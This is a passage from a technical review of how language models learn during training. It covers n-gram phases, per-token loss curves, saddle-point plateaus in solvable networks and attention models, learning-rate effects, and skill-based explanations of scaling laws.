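In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how general this order is. They used 1,418 checkpoints, including some from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and from GPT-2 models trained on a different collection of web text. They also trained 18 small models, six each of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV, from different random initializations. Neither Mamba nor RWKV uses standard attention. In every family, similarity to n-gram predictions peaked first for the smallest n and later for larger n. As similarity to longer n-grams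 grew, similarity to shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

To separate overlapping influences, Michaelov and colleagues fitted the log-probability that a model gave to each word as a weighted sum of three quantities: the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The weight on unigram frequency rose first, then fell while the 5-gram weight grew, and finally both levelled off. Similarity of meaning contributed from early on and throughout training, even after the fit had accounted for the n-grams.

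These three quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions, but that peak came early in training, when the models were predicting mostly by frequency, so it is little guide to a finished model. The share then dropped to little more than half in the largest Pythia models. Those models were improving on standard benchmarks during this last phase, which suggests that they had begun to use cues the three quantities do not capture. The test words were also easier than ordinary text in one respect, because each was a single token in every model's vocabulary and the sentences had no capital letters after the first word, which excluded nearly all names.

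This is good evidence that models rely on short patterns before longer ones. It is weaker evidence that they contain anything like an n-gram table, because any model that gradually learned to use more context, whatever its method, would probably make predictions closest to those of longer n-grams later in training. The correlations are also taken across thousands of words, so they do not show that the prediction of each word goes through every stage.

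Wang and colleagues estimated each token's learning time by fitting an S-shaped curve to its loss, and measured how much context the model needed to reach 90 per cent of its full predictive performance on that token. The average learning time rose steadily with the context needed, up to more than 256 tokens. Chang and colleagues found almost no such effect on age of acquisition, but they measured how much context was available, and a token with a hundred words before it can depend only on the last one.

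### Losses that rise

Researchers often call a rise in a token's loss "forgetting". How common it is depends on the model, the stage of training and the definition.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, took TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters that had already been through pretraining, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and called the loss falling or rising if the line changed by more than 0.2 nats from start to end. They divided the remaining tokens by whether the last loss was above or below the average:

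- 26 per cent had a falling loss;
- 51 per cent stayed low;
- 11 per cent stayed high;
- 12 per cent had a rising loss.

The model's predictions got worse for about one token in eight, even as the model improved overall. The threshold of 0.2 nats is modest, since a change of that size multiplies or divides a probability by 1.22. Fitting a straight line also doesn't separate sudden drops from gradual ones, and a loss that swings widely can count as flat. Lin and colleagues found that many of the tokens with strongly fluctuating losses came from messy text such as timetables, bibliographies and strings of odd symbols, although some were ordinary conjunctions and punctuation marks.

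These percentages come from continued training on a new kind of text and would probably differ for a model trained from random parameters. For many of the tokens whose loss stayed low, the main drop had presumably happened during the original pretraining. Some losses may have risen because the model was adapting its general habits to mathematical pages. Lin and colleagues used the losses of individual tokens mainly to choose which tokens to train on.

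Xia and colleagues observed that some tokens' losses rose during pretraining from scratch. They fitted a line to each token's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, and counted a trend only if it was statistically significant. They classed a token as stagnant if its perplexity stayed within 5 per cent of its average. These criteria classified only about 60 per cent of the tokens, and the fit treated unevenly spaced checkpoints as evenly spaced. Stagnant tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, and their share grew during training.

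More surprisingly, perplexity rose on some tokens. Xia and colleagues selected tokens that showed this rise in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training, then followed the same tokens in larger models. In the larger models, their perplexity rose at first and later fell. Noise in a single run cannot easily explain the rise, because it also appeared in models that were not used to select the tokens. They looked for properties the tokens shared, such as part of speech and position in the text, but found no clear pattern.

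The loss on an individual token can rise even when the model's predictions improve overall. Suppose that in some context one word follows 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and that a model at first gives each a probability of 0.5. When it learns the true proportions, its average loss in this context falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, but its loss on the less common word rises from 0.69 to 2.3 nats. Similarly, learning to copy made the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage, where the name was unexpected.

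Xia and colleagues produced longer examples by generating text that favoured words to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were mostly grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Every model's loss on this text fell at first. With more training, the loss levelled off for the smallest model and rose for the larger ones. The rise was progress, because the larger models were assigning a lower probability to odd text.

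The loss on some tokens rises during training and then falls again. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that were among both the most forgettable 5 per cent and the 5 per cent with the lowest final loss. For 92 per cent of them, the fitted curve rose sharply by more than 1.7 nats and later fell back. The curve does not show whether the model lost an ability and relearned it or replaced one way of predicting the token with another.

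### What agreement between runs can establish

Chang and colleagues' five training runs used different starting parameters and text orders, yet predictions for the same tokens improved and worsened at similar times. The random start and the text of a particular batch can't explain this similarity. The runs shared their training text, architecture and learning-rate schedule, any of which could affect the timing. For example, the learning rate kept increasing until step 10,000, well after the models had come closest to unigram predictions.

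The comparison by Michaelov and colleagues makes architecture a less likely source of the order of the phases. From step 80 onward, the predictions of their transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated at 0.93 or higher, both within and across architectures. The timing of the phases did vary. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later. The main source of the order therefore seems to be the text or the task of predicting it, while the training set-up affects the timing. Michaelov and colleagues favour the task, but both of their training collections are largely English, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

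Wang and colleagues trained two models on synthetic arithmetic problems of ten lengths, one with every length equally common and the other with short problems much more common. The orders in which the two models learned 5,955 test problems had a correlation of 0.87, although individual problems changed position, especially those learned late. Frequency alone therefore cannot explain the order. But long problems never outnumbered short ones in either mixture, so the experiment does not show whether enough practice on long problems could reverse the order.

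A stable order also helps explain why average loss predicts so much about a model. When Xia and colleagues plotted token curves against average perplexity instead of computing time, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. Accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in the prompt, followed average perplexity in much the same way. On six of these tasks, accuracy seemed to rise suddenly at a certain model size when the researchers compared finished models, but it grew gradually, if unevenly, during training. All the models had the same training data and vocabulary, which probably made the overlap closer than it would be between unrelated models.

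Chang and colleagues also argue from the late drops that some abilities can be learned only after others. The training text is statistically the same at every step, so if a token's loss drops at the same late point in every run, the model must have reached a state that makes the improvement possible. Their conclusion is plausible, and induction heads are a case where two parts depend on each other. But the required state could also be partial progress on the same ability, built up slowly from rare examples without any separate prerequisite, and the loss curve would look the same.

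A token's loss curve does not identify the mechanism behind an improvement. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can reach the same loss on a token by relying on the token's frequency at one checkpoint and on a more elaborate use of context at another. Predicting one token can also draw on several abilities. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the loss on "are" could fall when the model learns that the word is common, again when it learns that a verb is due, and again when it learns to match the verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet". A single learning time would record only one of these changes, and the curve alone could not show which.

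## Theory: why gradient descent produces plateaus and sudden drops

Loss curves show when a prediction improves, but not why it improves late and then quickly. In simple enough networks, researchers can find the reason by solving the equations of training. Usually, the output depends on a product of parameters, so each parameter has almost no gradient until the others have grown.

### The simplest case

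Take a network that multiplies its input by a parameter a and then by a parameter b. Training should bring the product ab to a target s, so the loss is ½(s − ab)². (Most solvable models use squared error like this instead of the negative log-probability.) Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. It gives

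da/dt = b(s − ab),
db/dt = a(s − ab).

The speed of a is proportional to b, and the speed of b is proportional to a. If both start near zero, both barely move at first. The equations also keep a² − b² constant, so if a and b start equal, they stay equal. Writing u for the product ab, the product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab), and with a = b this becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The solution from a starting value u₀ is an S-shaped curve:

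u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

It reaches half of s at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

For u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 2 at t = 1.90 and a pattern of strength 1 at t = 3.45. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times are about 190 and 345 steps.

The parameters change throughout the plateau. For s = 1, the product grows tenfold by t = 1.16, from 0.001 to 0.01, but the loss falls by less than 2 per cent. The product later takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its target. If u₀ is a thousand times smaller, the halfway point moves to t = 6.91, but the rise still takes 2.2 units. A smaller initial value therefore makes the change look more sudden because the plateau before it is longer.

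Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this with a model that has a single parameter θ in place of the product. Its equation is dθ/dt = s − θ, so it learns fastest at the start, with no plateau, and is halfway to any target at t = 0.69.

Two parameters also give no plateau if one starts large. With a = 1 and b = 0.001, the product is again 0.001, but it initially grows about 500 times faster than when both factors are equal. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues fixed parts of an induction circuit at their working values, the remaining part learned smoothly.

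### From one saddle point to the next

At a = b = 0, both gradients are zero, so gradient flow that starts exactly there never moves. The loss falls if a and b increase together and rises if they move in opposite directions. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point. Training slows down near a saddle point because the gradient there is small.

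Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the same S-shaped curve can describe learning in a network with many inputs and outputs. Their network passes its input through two weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. A single matrix could compute the same result, but adding the second changes how the network learns.

Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are connected. Under the right starting conditions, the network learns each mode independently of the others, and the mode's learned strength u follows du/dt = 2u(s − u).

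Such a network has a saddle point for each incomplete set of learned modes. With three modes and enough hidden units, there are eight possible sets, and only the complete one is a minimum. Near the first saddle, where the network has learned nothing, each mode grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the strongest grows fastest. Once the network has learned that mode, no error remains to change it further. The other modes are still small, so the network is near another saddle and the loss levels off again, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

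The stages are more distinct when the starting value u₀ is smaller. With u₀ = 0.001, the network has already learned 12 per cent of the strength-1 pattern by the time it has learned 90 per cent of the strength-2 pattern, so there is hardly a plateau between them. With u₀ = 0.000001, it has learned only 0.4 per cent of the strength-1 pattern by that point. Modes of similar strength also overlap, and models that sum many such curves into a power law rely on this kind of overlap.

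Learning speed depends on frequency as well as strength. In the version of the equation that Nam and colleagues use, the growth rate also includes the mean square of the input feature. If a feature is absent from nine examples in ten, the network therefore learns it about ten times more slowly than if it were always present. This may partly explain why language models learn common tokens earlier.

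For their exact solution, Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and small starting weights already aligned with the modes. They then simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, and nonlinear tanh networks, on 32 input patterns arranged in a hierarchy. The formula approximated both reasonably well, but they cautioned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

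Proofs for nonlinear networks cover less of the training path. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deep networks that start with small weights leave the saddle at zero. ReLU is a common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. They proved that in the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which means at least twice as large at layer 16. The network's deeper layers therefore begin with something close to a single pattern. Bantzis and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the network then visits a sequence of saddles.

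*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks with one framework. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few hidden units, which in an attention layer means few heads. In this framework, a network adds units to its solution as it leaves successive saddles.

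### Solvable models of attention

Attention has the same multiplicative structure, since a head's effect depends on its query, key and value weights together. The usual solvable version is linear attention. It omits the softmax, which turns matching scores into attention weights that sum to 1, but its output is still a nonlinear function of the prompt.

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained such a layer on linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer w from the pairs.

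Zhang and colleagues first merged each head's query and key matrices into one, as many theorists do. The prediction then depends on a product of the weights in the merged matrix and those in the value matrix. Training has only two kinds of fixed point, the saddle at zero and the set of best solutions. The loss stays on one plateau and then drops once. The plateau's length grows with the logarithm of 1 over the initial weight size. For inputs with uncorrelated components of equal variance, they obtained an exact solution, which is S-shaped.

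When the query and key matrices are separate, as in real transformers, the prediction depends on a product of three sets of weights. For inputs with D dimensions, there are 2^D fixed points, and the loss falls in D steps from small initial weights. In a simulation with four dimensions and four heads, each with rank-one queries and keys, the loss dropped four times and the heights of the plateaus matched the theory. At each drop, the key weights of one head aligned with another principal component of the inputs (a direction along which they vary). After the first drop, the model was already doing regression in context, but with only the component along which the inputs varied most.

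Both versions can end with approximately the same regression method, but one acquires it in a single jump and the other improves it in stages. The shape of the loss curve therefore depends on how the network represents the computation as well as on the task. Zhang and colleagues also saw one drop or several in the corresponding softmax models, but only in experiments.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar reduction. If the query and key matrices start as the same small multiple of the identity matrix, they stay equal and each coordinate follows its own equation. This initialization is the matrix version of starting with a = b.

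Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, merged the query and key matrices and fixed the value matrix, which left only one set of weights to train. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights, and each direction approaches its final value exponentially, without a plateau. This result and those of Zhang and colleagues show that in-context regression can be learned gradually.

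Bai and Huang did find a different kind of sharp change, between models trained on different amounts of data. With ten training prompts, the training loss fell while the test loss rose, because the model was memorising. With 100 prompts, both losses fell. This comparison does not show a sudden change during any one training run.

Small initial weights can also determine which parts of an attention layer learn first. In the model studied in *Focus and Dilution* (2026), training starts near the saddle at zero. During the first stage, two other weight matrices grow while the query and key weights stay small. The loss has no first-order dependence on the query-key product at that point, so little pushes the attention pattern away from uniform. This stage lasts for a time of order ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial size of the weights.

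### Why training pauses at short patterns

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, looked for plateaus in a task closer to language. They generated each sequence from its own randomly drawn n-gram model, so a transformer had to estimate next-token probabilities from the sequence itself. A bigram solution finds earlier occurrences of the current token and averages what followed them, as an induction head does. A trigram solution does the same with the last two tokens.

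The main result is that lower-order solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero. The argument uses explicit parameters for a two-layer transformer in which each first-layer head fetches the token a fixed distance back and the second layer compares the results. Switching off the heads that look furthest back turns a trigram solution into a bigram one. The gradient at these lower-order solutions approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the attention weights get larger.

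The loss plateaus because errors cancel. Suppose C follows the sequence A B 90 per cent of the time and D B 30 per cent of the time, and the two sequences are equally common. A model that uses only B gives C a probability of 60 per cent, which is correct on average but 30 points too low after A B and 30 points too high after D B. A small parameter change that depends only on B affects both predictions equally, so the gradient in that direction is zero. To do better, an attention head has to retrieve the token before B and the second layer has to use it. While both are switched off, changing just one doesn't reduce the loss.

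Varre and colleagues then trained a transformer on trigram sequences of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of five. Its two first-layer heads initially spread their attention over all earlier tokens. Later both attended to the previous token, and the loss plateaued while the model behaved like a bigram estimator. The loss dropped again when one head switched to the token two places back. In another run, on 4-gram sequences, the plateaus matched the losses of the lower-order solutions.

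The theorem explains why training would slow down near these solutions, but not why it reaches them or how it leaves them. The proof covers infinitely long sequences, and Varre and colleagues note that it is unclear even which estimator a transformer ends up with on shorter ones. Under certain assumptions, solutions that use only the token two places back are also near-stationary, so the existence of plateaus does not explain why a model would learn from the nearest token first.

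Chang and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues found that language models also pass through n-gram stages. Those stages reflect n-gram frequencies in the whole training set, which a model stores in its parameters, whereas Varre and colleagues studied frequencies within one prompt. The cancellation argument applies more widely, but only if the gradients of the model's log-probabilities depend on the short context alone. In a large network with many partly formed heads, some heads probably already respond to tokens before that context, in which case the gradient need not vanish.

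### A landscape with two parameters

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) presents a minimal model of how training escapes such a plateau. The sequences come from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, so the best general solution is a bigram estimate from the prompt.

They used the symmetry between the states to reduce a two-layer transformer to eight parameters plus settings for relative position. Two numbers accounted for most of the change during training. The first, δ, controls how strongly the first attention layer focuses on the previous state. The second, β, controls how strongly the second layer focuses on positions that came just after an earlier occurrence of the current state. The model predicts each state according to how often it has appeared when both numbers are zero, and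 has an induction head when both are large.

The loss as a function of β and δ has a shallow basin around zero, then a sharp cliff, then a lower basin. A rough calculation near zero leaves only a term in the product βδ, so the origin is a saddle like the one at a = b = 0. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the product is also positive when β and δ are both negative, yet training consistently makes both positive.

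Gibson and colleagues found two small terms that tilt the first basin. In a random Markov chain, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the one before the current state, so attending to the previous state helps a little even without an induction head, and this increases δ. A similar weak correlation increases β. For sequences of length N, the two slopes are proportional to 1/N and ln(N)/N. They always point towards the induction head, so the model can leave the plateau without a lucky fluctuation. Once β and δ are around 1, the exponentials in the softmax make the loss fall steeply.

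To test this, they resampled the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removed the correlation behind the growth of δ. As the theory predicted, β still increased in proportion to t, but δ now increased in proportion to t², because only its link with β was left. This result is better evidence for the mechanism than a similar-looking loss curve, since many mechanisms can produce a plateau and a drop.

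The model also predicts that when training uses only the final prediction in each sequence, the plateau's length is proportional to N/ln N, where N is the number of states. Doubling N from 512 to 1,024 therefore makes the plateau about 1.8 times longer. Simulations confirmed this scaling in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP.

Language models seem to show the opposite trend. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the context length makes induction heads begin to form after about 35 per cent fewer steps. In Gibson and colleagues' model, doubling it from 512 to 1,024 lengthens the wait by about 60 per cent, even when the model predicts the next state at every position, as language models do. Unlike Markov chains, real text has long-range repetition, which longer contexts make more useful. The optimizer may also matter, since Gibson and colleagues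 say that more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings have effects their theory doesn't cover.

Whether the induction head forms at all depends on what else the network is learning. With fewer than about 94 different chains in the training data, the full transformer began to memorise them before it formed an induction head. Near that number, some random starts produced an induction head fairly soon, while others produced none within 50,000 iterations. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled this threshold. Gibson and colleagues interpret this as a race between circuits, in which the first to improve predictions then receives more of the gradient. When the network memorised, it moved gradually rather than abruptly from recognising chains by the frequencies of their states to recognising them by their transitions.

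### What real training changes

Each theory simplifies training differently, so the gap between theory and practice is not the same for all of them.

| Result | Main assumptions | What a pretraining run changes |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues: modes learned in order of strength | Linear network; uncorrelated inputs; small, aligned starting weights | Nonlinear layers; correlated tokens; random starting weights that are not tiny |
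| Zhang and colleagues: one drop or several | One attention layer without softmax; synthetic regression; small starting weights | Many layers with softmax and MLPs; ordinary text |
| Bai and Huang: no plateau | One linear attention layer; fixed value matrix; synthetic regression | All the matrices learn together |
| Varre and colleagues: near-stationary n-gram solutions | Synthetic sequences of unlimited length; very large attention weights; fixed value matrix in the second layer | Limited contexts; finite weights; many heads at different stages |
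| Gibson and colleagues: basin, cliff and basin | Markov chains; reduced transformer; plain gradient descent | Varied text; many interacting circuits; adaptive optimizers |

The S-shaped curve depends on the optimizer, because it requires updates that shrink with the gradient. Adam divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so if the gradients had no noise, a and b would grow at a nearly constant speed however small their gradients were. If the product again started at u₀ = 0.001 and each parameter moved at a speed of 1, the product would reach half of a strength-1 target at t = 0.68 and half of a strength-2 target at t = 0.97. The long plateau would be gone, and the weaker pattern would reach its halfway point first.

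Yet Varre and colleagues trained with Adam and still saw plateaus. One likely reason is that gradients from small batches are noisy. The noise keeps Adam's measure of gradient size large even when the useful part of the gradient is small, so the useful part of each update stays small.

Changing the optimizer can make the training path depend on how theorists write the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses linear attention under spectral gradient flow, an idealised form of the optimizer Muon. Replacing the full query, key and value matrices with a more compact description changes the path of spectral gradient flow but not that of ordinary gradient flow.

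We have good reason to expect plateaus wherever several weak parts must work together, but it is less clear that a large language model moves through a definite series of saddles. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have not fully established how saddle-to-saddle dynamics relate to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

### River valleys and learning rates

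Some drops in loss have a different cause. Researchers who study learning-rate schedules often picture the loss landscape as a river valley, with steep walls and a riverbed that slopes gently downhill. The parameters move slowly along the river, while the random choice of each batch keeps pushing them up the walls.

A simple version of the picture has one coordinate x along the river and another, y, across it:

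L = L₀ − gx + ½hy².

Here g is the gentle slope of the river and h is the curvature of the walls. With learning rate η, movement along the river lowers the loss by ηg² per step. If the noise in the gradient across the valley has variance σ², the parameters settle into bouncing between the walls, which adds an average of

ησ²/(4 − 2ηh)

to the loss. A high learning rate therefore moves the model faster along the river but keeps it higher up the walls.

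If g = 0.02 and h and σ² are both 1, the bouncing adds 0.026 to the loss at a learning rate of 0.1. Cutting the rate to 0.01 reduces this to 0.0025. In the 100 steps after the cut, the loss falls by about 0.021, compared with 0.004 if the rate had stayed at 0.1. But the model then moves along the river a tenth as fast, and after about 660 steps a run that had kept the higher rate would have the lower loss. This is a reason to keep the learning rate high for most of training and reduce it near the end.

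The calculation assumes a straight river, walls of constant steepness and noise that never changes. A real landscape has many steep directions and its curvature changes during training, so the formula is only a guide to the direction of the effect. The picture also divides the landscape only by steepness, which doesn't show which abilities improve. A cut in the learning rate can make the loss fall quickly because the parameters bounce less, even if no new circuit has formed.

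Near a saddle point, by contrast, lowering the learning rate delays the drop in loss. In the first example, getting halfway to learning the strength-1 pattern takes about 345 steps at a rate of 0.01 and 3,450 at 0.001. A sudden drop just after a cut in the learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the model has acquired an ability, because the valley alone could explain it. A drop at a constant rate is harder to explain that way.

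## Scaling laws as the sum of many separate learning events

Drops in loss at many different times would average out to a smooth curve, but that curve would follow a power law only if the drops were spread over training in a particular way. One explanation for such a spread is that a language model has a very large number of skills to learn, and some of them are needed far more often than others to predict text.

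### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, which a model either has or lacks. They called the pieces quanta, or skills, and ranked them from the most to the least used. The chance that a token depends on the k-th skill is

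p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on a single skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, Δ. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has an excess loss, above the floor, of

Δ (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...) ≈ Δ n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The excess loss follows a power law because the skill frequencies do, and the exponent drops by one because the loss sums over all the skills not yet learned.

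To get from skills to training steps, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the k-th skill takes a time proportional to k^(α+1). After S steps the model has learned a number of skills proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), which leaves an excess loss proportional to

S^(−α/(α+1)).

The exponent for the amount of data is the same if each skill needs a fixed number of examples. The exponent for model size is α if each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters.

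If α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the number of learned skills cuts the excess loss tenfold, since 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. The rarest of these skills is 1,000 times rarer than the rarest one learned before the increase, since 100^1.5 = 1,000, so the model needs 1,000 times as many steps to learn it. This matches the step exponent of 1/3, which also predicts a tenfold cut in excess loss, since 1,000^(−1/3) = 0.1.

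The result does not require every skill to reduce the loss by the same amount. If a model starts by predicting rare tokens from their frequency alone, rarer skills reduce the loss more on each token where they apply. This multiplies part of the excess loss by a logarithm of n, but the curve is still close to a power law when n is large.

### A task with known skills

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a dataset whose required skills they knew in advance. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 bits indicate which of 500 subtasks applies, and the other 100 are random. For each subtask, the network must predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits of those 100 is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which three bits matter. Parity suits this test because using only two of the three bits is no better than guessing.

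The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on subtasks with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.4) (α = 0.4). The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, following an S-shaped curve like those of the solvable models. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law.

However, the measured exponent for training steps was about 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Michaud and colleagues traced the difference to rare subtasks, which the network learned sooner than expected, with learning time proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1). By itself, this would raise the exponent only to 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4), or 0.35. Another likely cause is that there were only 500 subtasks, so the loss fell faster as the network ran out of subtasks to learn.

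The experiment shows that a smooth power law can consist of abrupt drops when the data has the right structure, but it is only a proof of concept because the researchers built that structure into the data.

### Looking for skills in a language model

Michaud and colleagues then measured the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. If tokens were like parity subtasks, most would have either a high loss or a low one. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but there was no second peak at high loss. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats.

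The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, while the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, the researchers called the first kind of token monogenic, because a single skill would explain the drop, and the second kind polygenic, because several skills would each have to contribute.

The idea of polygenic tokens is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption and thought a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

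To find skills without naming them in advance, they grouped tokens by gradient. If a model uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, the losses on both should respond to changes in the same parameters. They chose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model they studied already predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier text. They then computed the gradient of the model's loss on each token, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used a standard clustering method to group tokens with similar gradients.

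With 400 clusters, many made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, usually in contexts where it was correct for the same reason.

The theory also predicts how large the clusters should be. Average loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of about 0.083, so the frequencies of skills should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of −1.24 for clusters ranked 100 to 1,000, with an uncertainty they estimated at 0.2 or more, and considered the result encouraging.

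This support is weak. On sparse parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, an error larger than the gap between prediction and measurement in the language model. The prediction also depends on how one fits the scaling law. A small exponent like 0.083 is typical of fits without a floor, such as those of Kaplan and colleagues. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit has a floor and an exponent of 0.348 for model size, which would predict −1.35. The measurement lies between the two predictions and cannot rule out either. In addition, the clusters come from tokens that a very small model already predicts well, so they omit the rarer skills that larger models would add.

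The exponents for training steps don't match the prediction well either. An exponent of 0.083 for model size implies about 0.077 for steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06 in the Pythia models. The loss therefore fell more slowly than predicted, unlike on sparse parity, where networks seemed to learn rare skills earlier than predicted.

### How long each skill takes

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives learning times from equations for training instead of assuming them. The model has the parity skills built in, and for each skill it trains two numbers whose product sets the skill's strength. Each strength therefore follows the S-shaped curve already derived for such a product, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. A skill half as common takes twice as long to appear and twice as long to complete.

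Adding up the S-shaped curves gives the same exponents as the quantization model. Nam and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute, defined as parameters times steps, between model size and training length. A larger model is only worthwhile if training lasts long enough for it to learn its rarest skill. With α = 0.5, cutting excess loss tenfold takes 100 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as many steps, or 100,000 times as much compute. In general, the exponent for compute is α/(α+2).

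They then tried to predict when an ordinary two-layer network, which has no built-in skills, would learn each of five parity skills. They adjusted one constant to match a network learning a single skill, then kept it fixed. The predicted starting times were close to the actual ones. The network took longer than predicted to perfect each skill, because several hidden units contributed to it and some learned slowly. In a transformer trained on five skills with α = 0.9, the starting times were proportional to k^1.9, again as predicted.

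These predictions work because each input requires exactly one skill, so learning one skill has no effect on the others. Language skills are rarely this independent, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot capture complex interactions between skills.

The optimizer also affects how learning time depends on a skill's frequency. Nam and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent on random batches, which naturally makes learning time fall as frequency rises. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which helps networks learn rare skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and progress on it became rapid just as the network finished learning the other, a pattern they named the Domino effect.

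It is easiest to understand with SignGD, a simplified form of Adam that moves every parameter by the same small amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the network is still learning the common task, that task's larger gradient determines the direction for nearly all parameters. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient disappears and the rarer task's gradient determines the direction, so the network learns the rarer task at full speed.

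In the Domino model, a network learns one skill at a time, and every skill takes the same number of steps to learn, however rare it is. The number of skills learned is therefore proportional to the number of training steps S, so the excess loss is proportional to S^(−α).

| Model | Time to reach the k-th skill | Exponent for model size | Exponent for steps | Extra steps for a tenfold cut, if α = 0.5 |
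|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | proportional to k^(α+1) | α | α/(α+1) | 1,000 times |
| Solvable model with S-shaped curves | proportional to k^(α+1) | α | α/(α+1) | 1,000 times |
| Domino model | proportional to k | α | α | 100 times |

The Domino model assumes that each skill is far more common than the next, which a power law does not satisfy. With α = 0.5, the 100th skill is only 1.5 per cent more common than the 101st. Strict order turns out not to be necessary for the exponent, though. In a less simplified version, Liu and colleagues let all the skills compete. If u_k is the part of skill k that the network has yet to learn, then

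du_k/dt = −η p_k u_k / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀).

Each skill gets a share of the available learning speed, and N₀ sets how much speed is wasted. For power-law frequencies, their solution gives a learning time for the first n skills of roughly

t ≈ A n + B N₀ n^(α+1),

where A and B are constants. Without waste, the exponent is that of the Domino model, even though neighbouring skills overlap. With waste, the other term eventually dominates and the exponent becomes that of the quantization model. In the simulations, N₀ was larger with noisier gradients, smaller batches and higher learning rates. This agrees with the earlier point that noise makes Adam behave more like ordinary gradient descent. It may also be why, when Liu and colleagues repeated the sparse parity experiment with various Adam settings, the best-performing ones mostly gave exponents between the two predictions.

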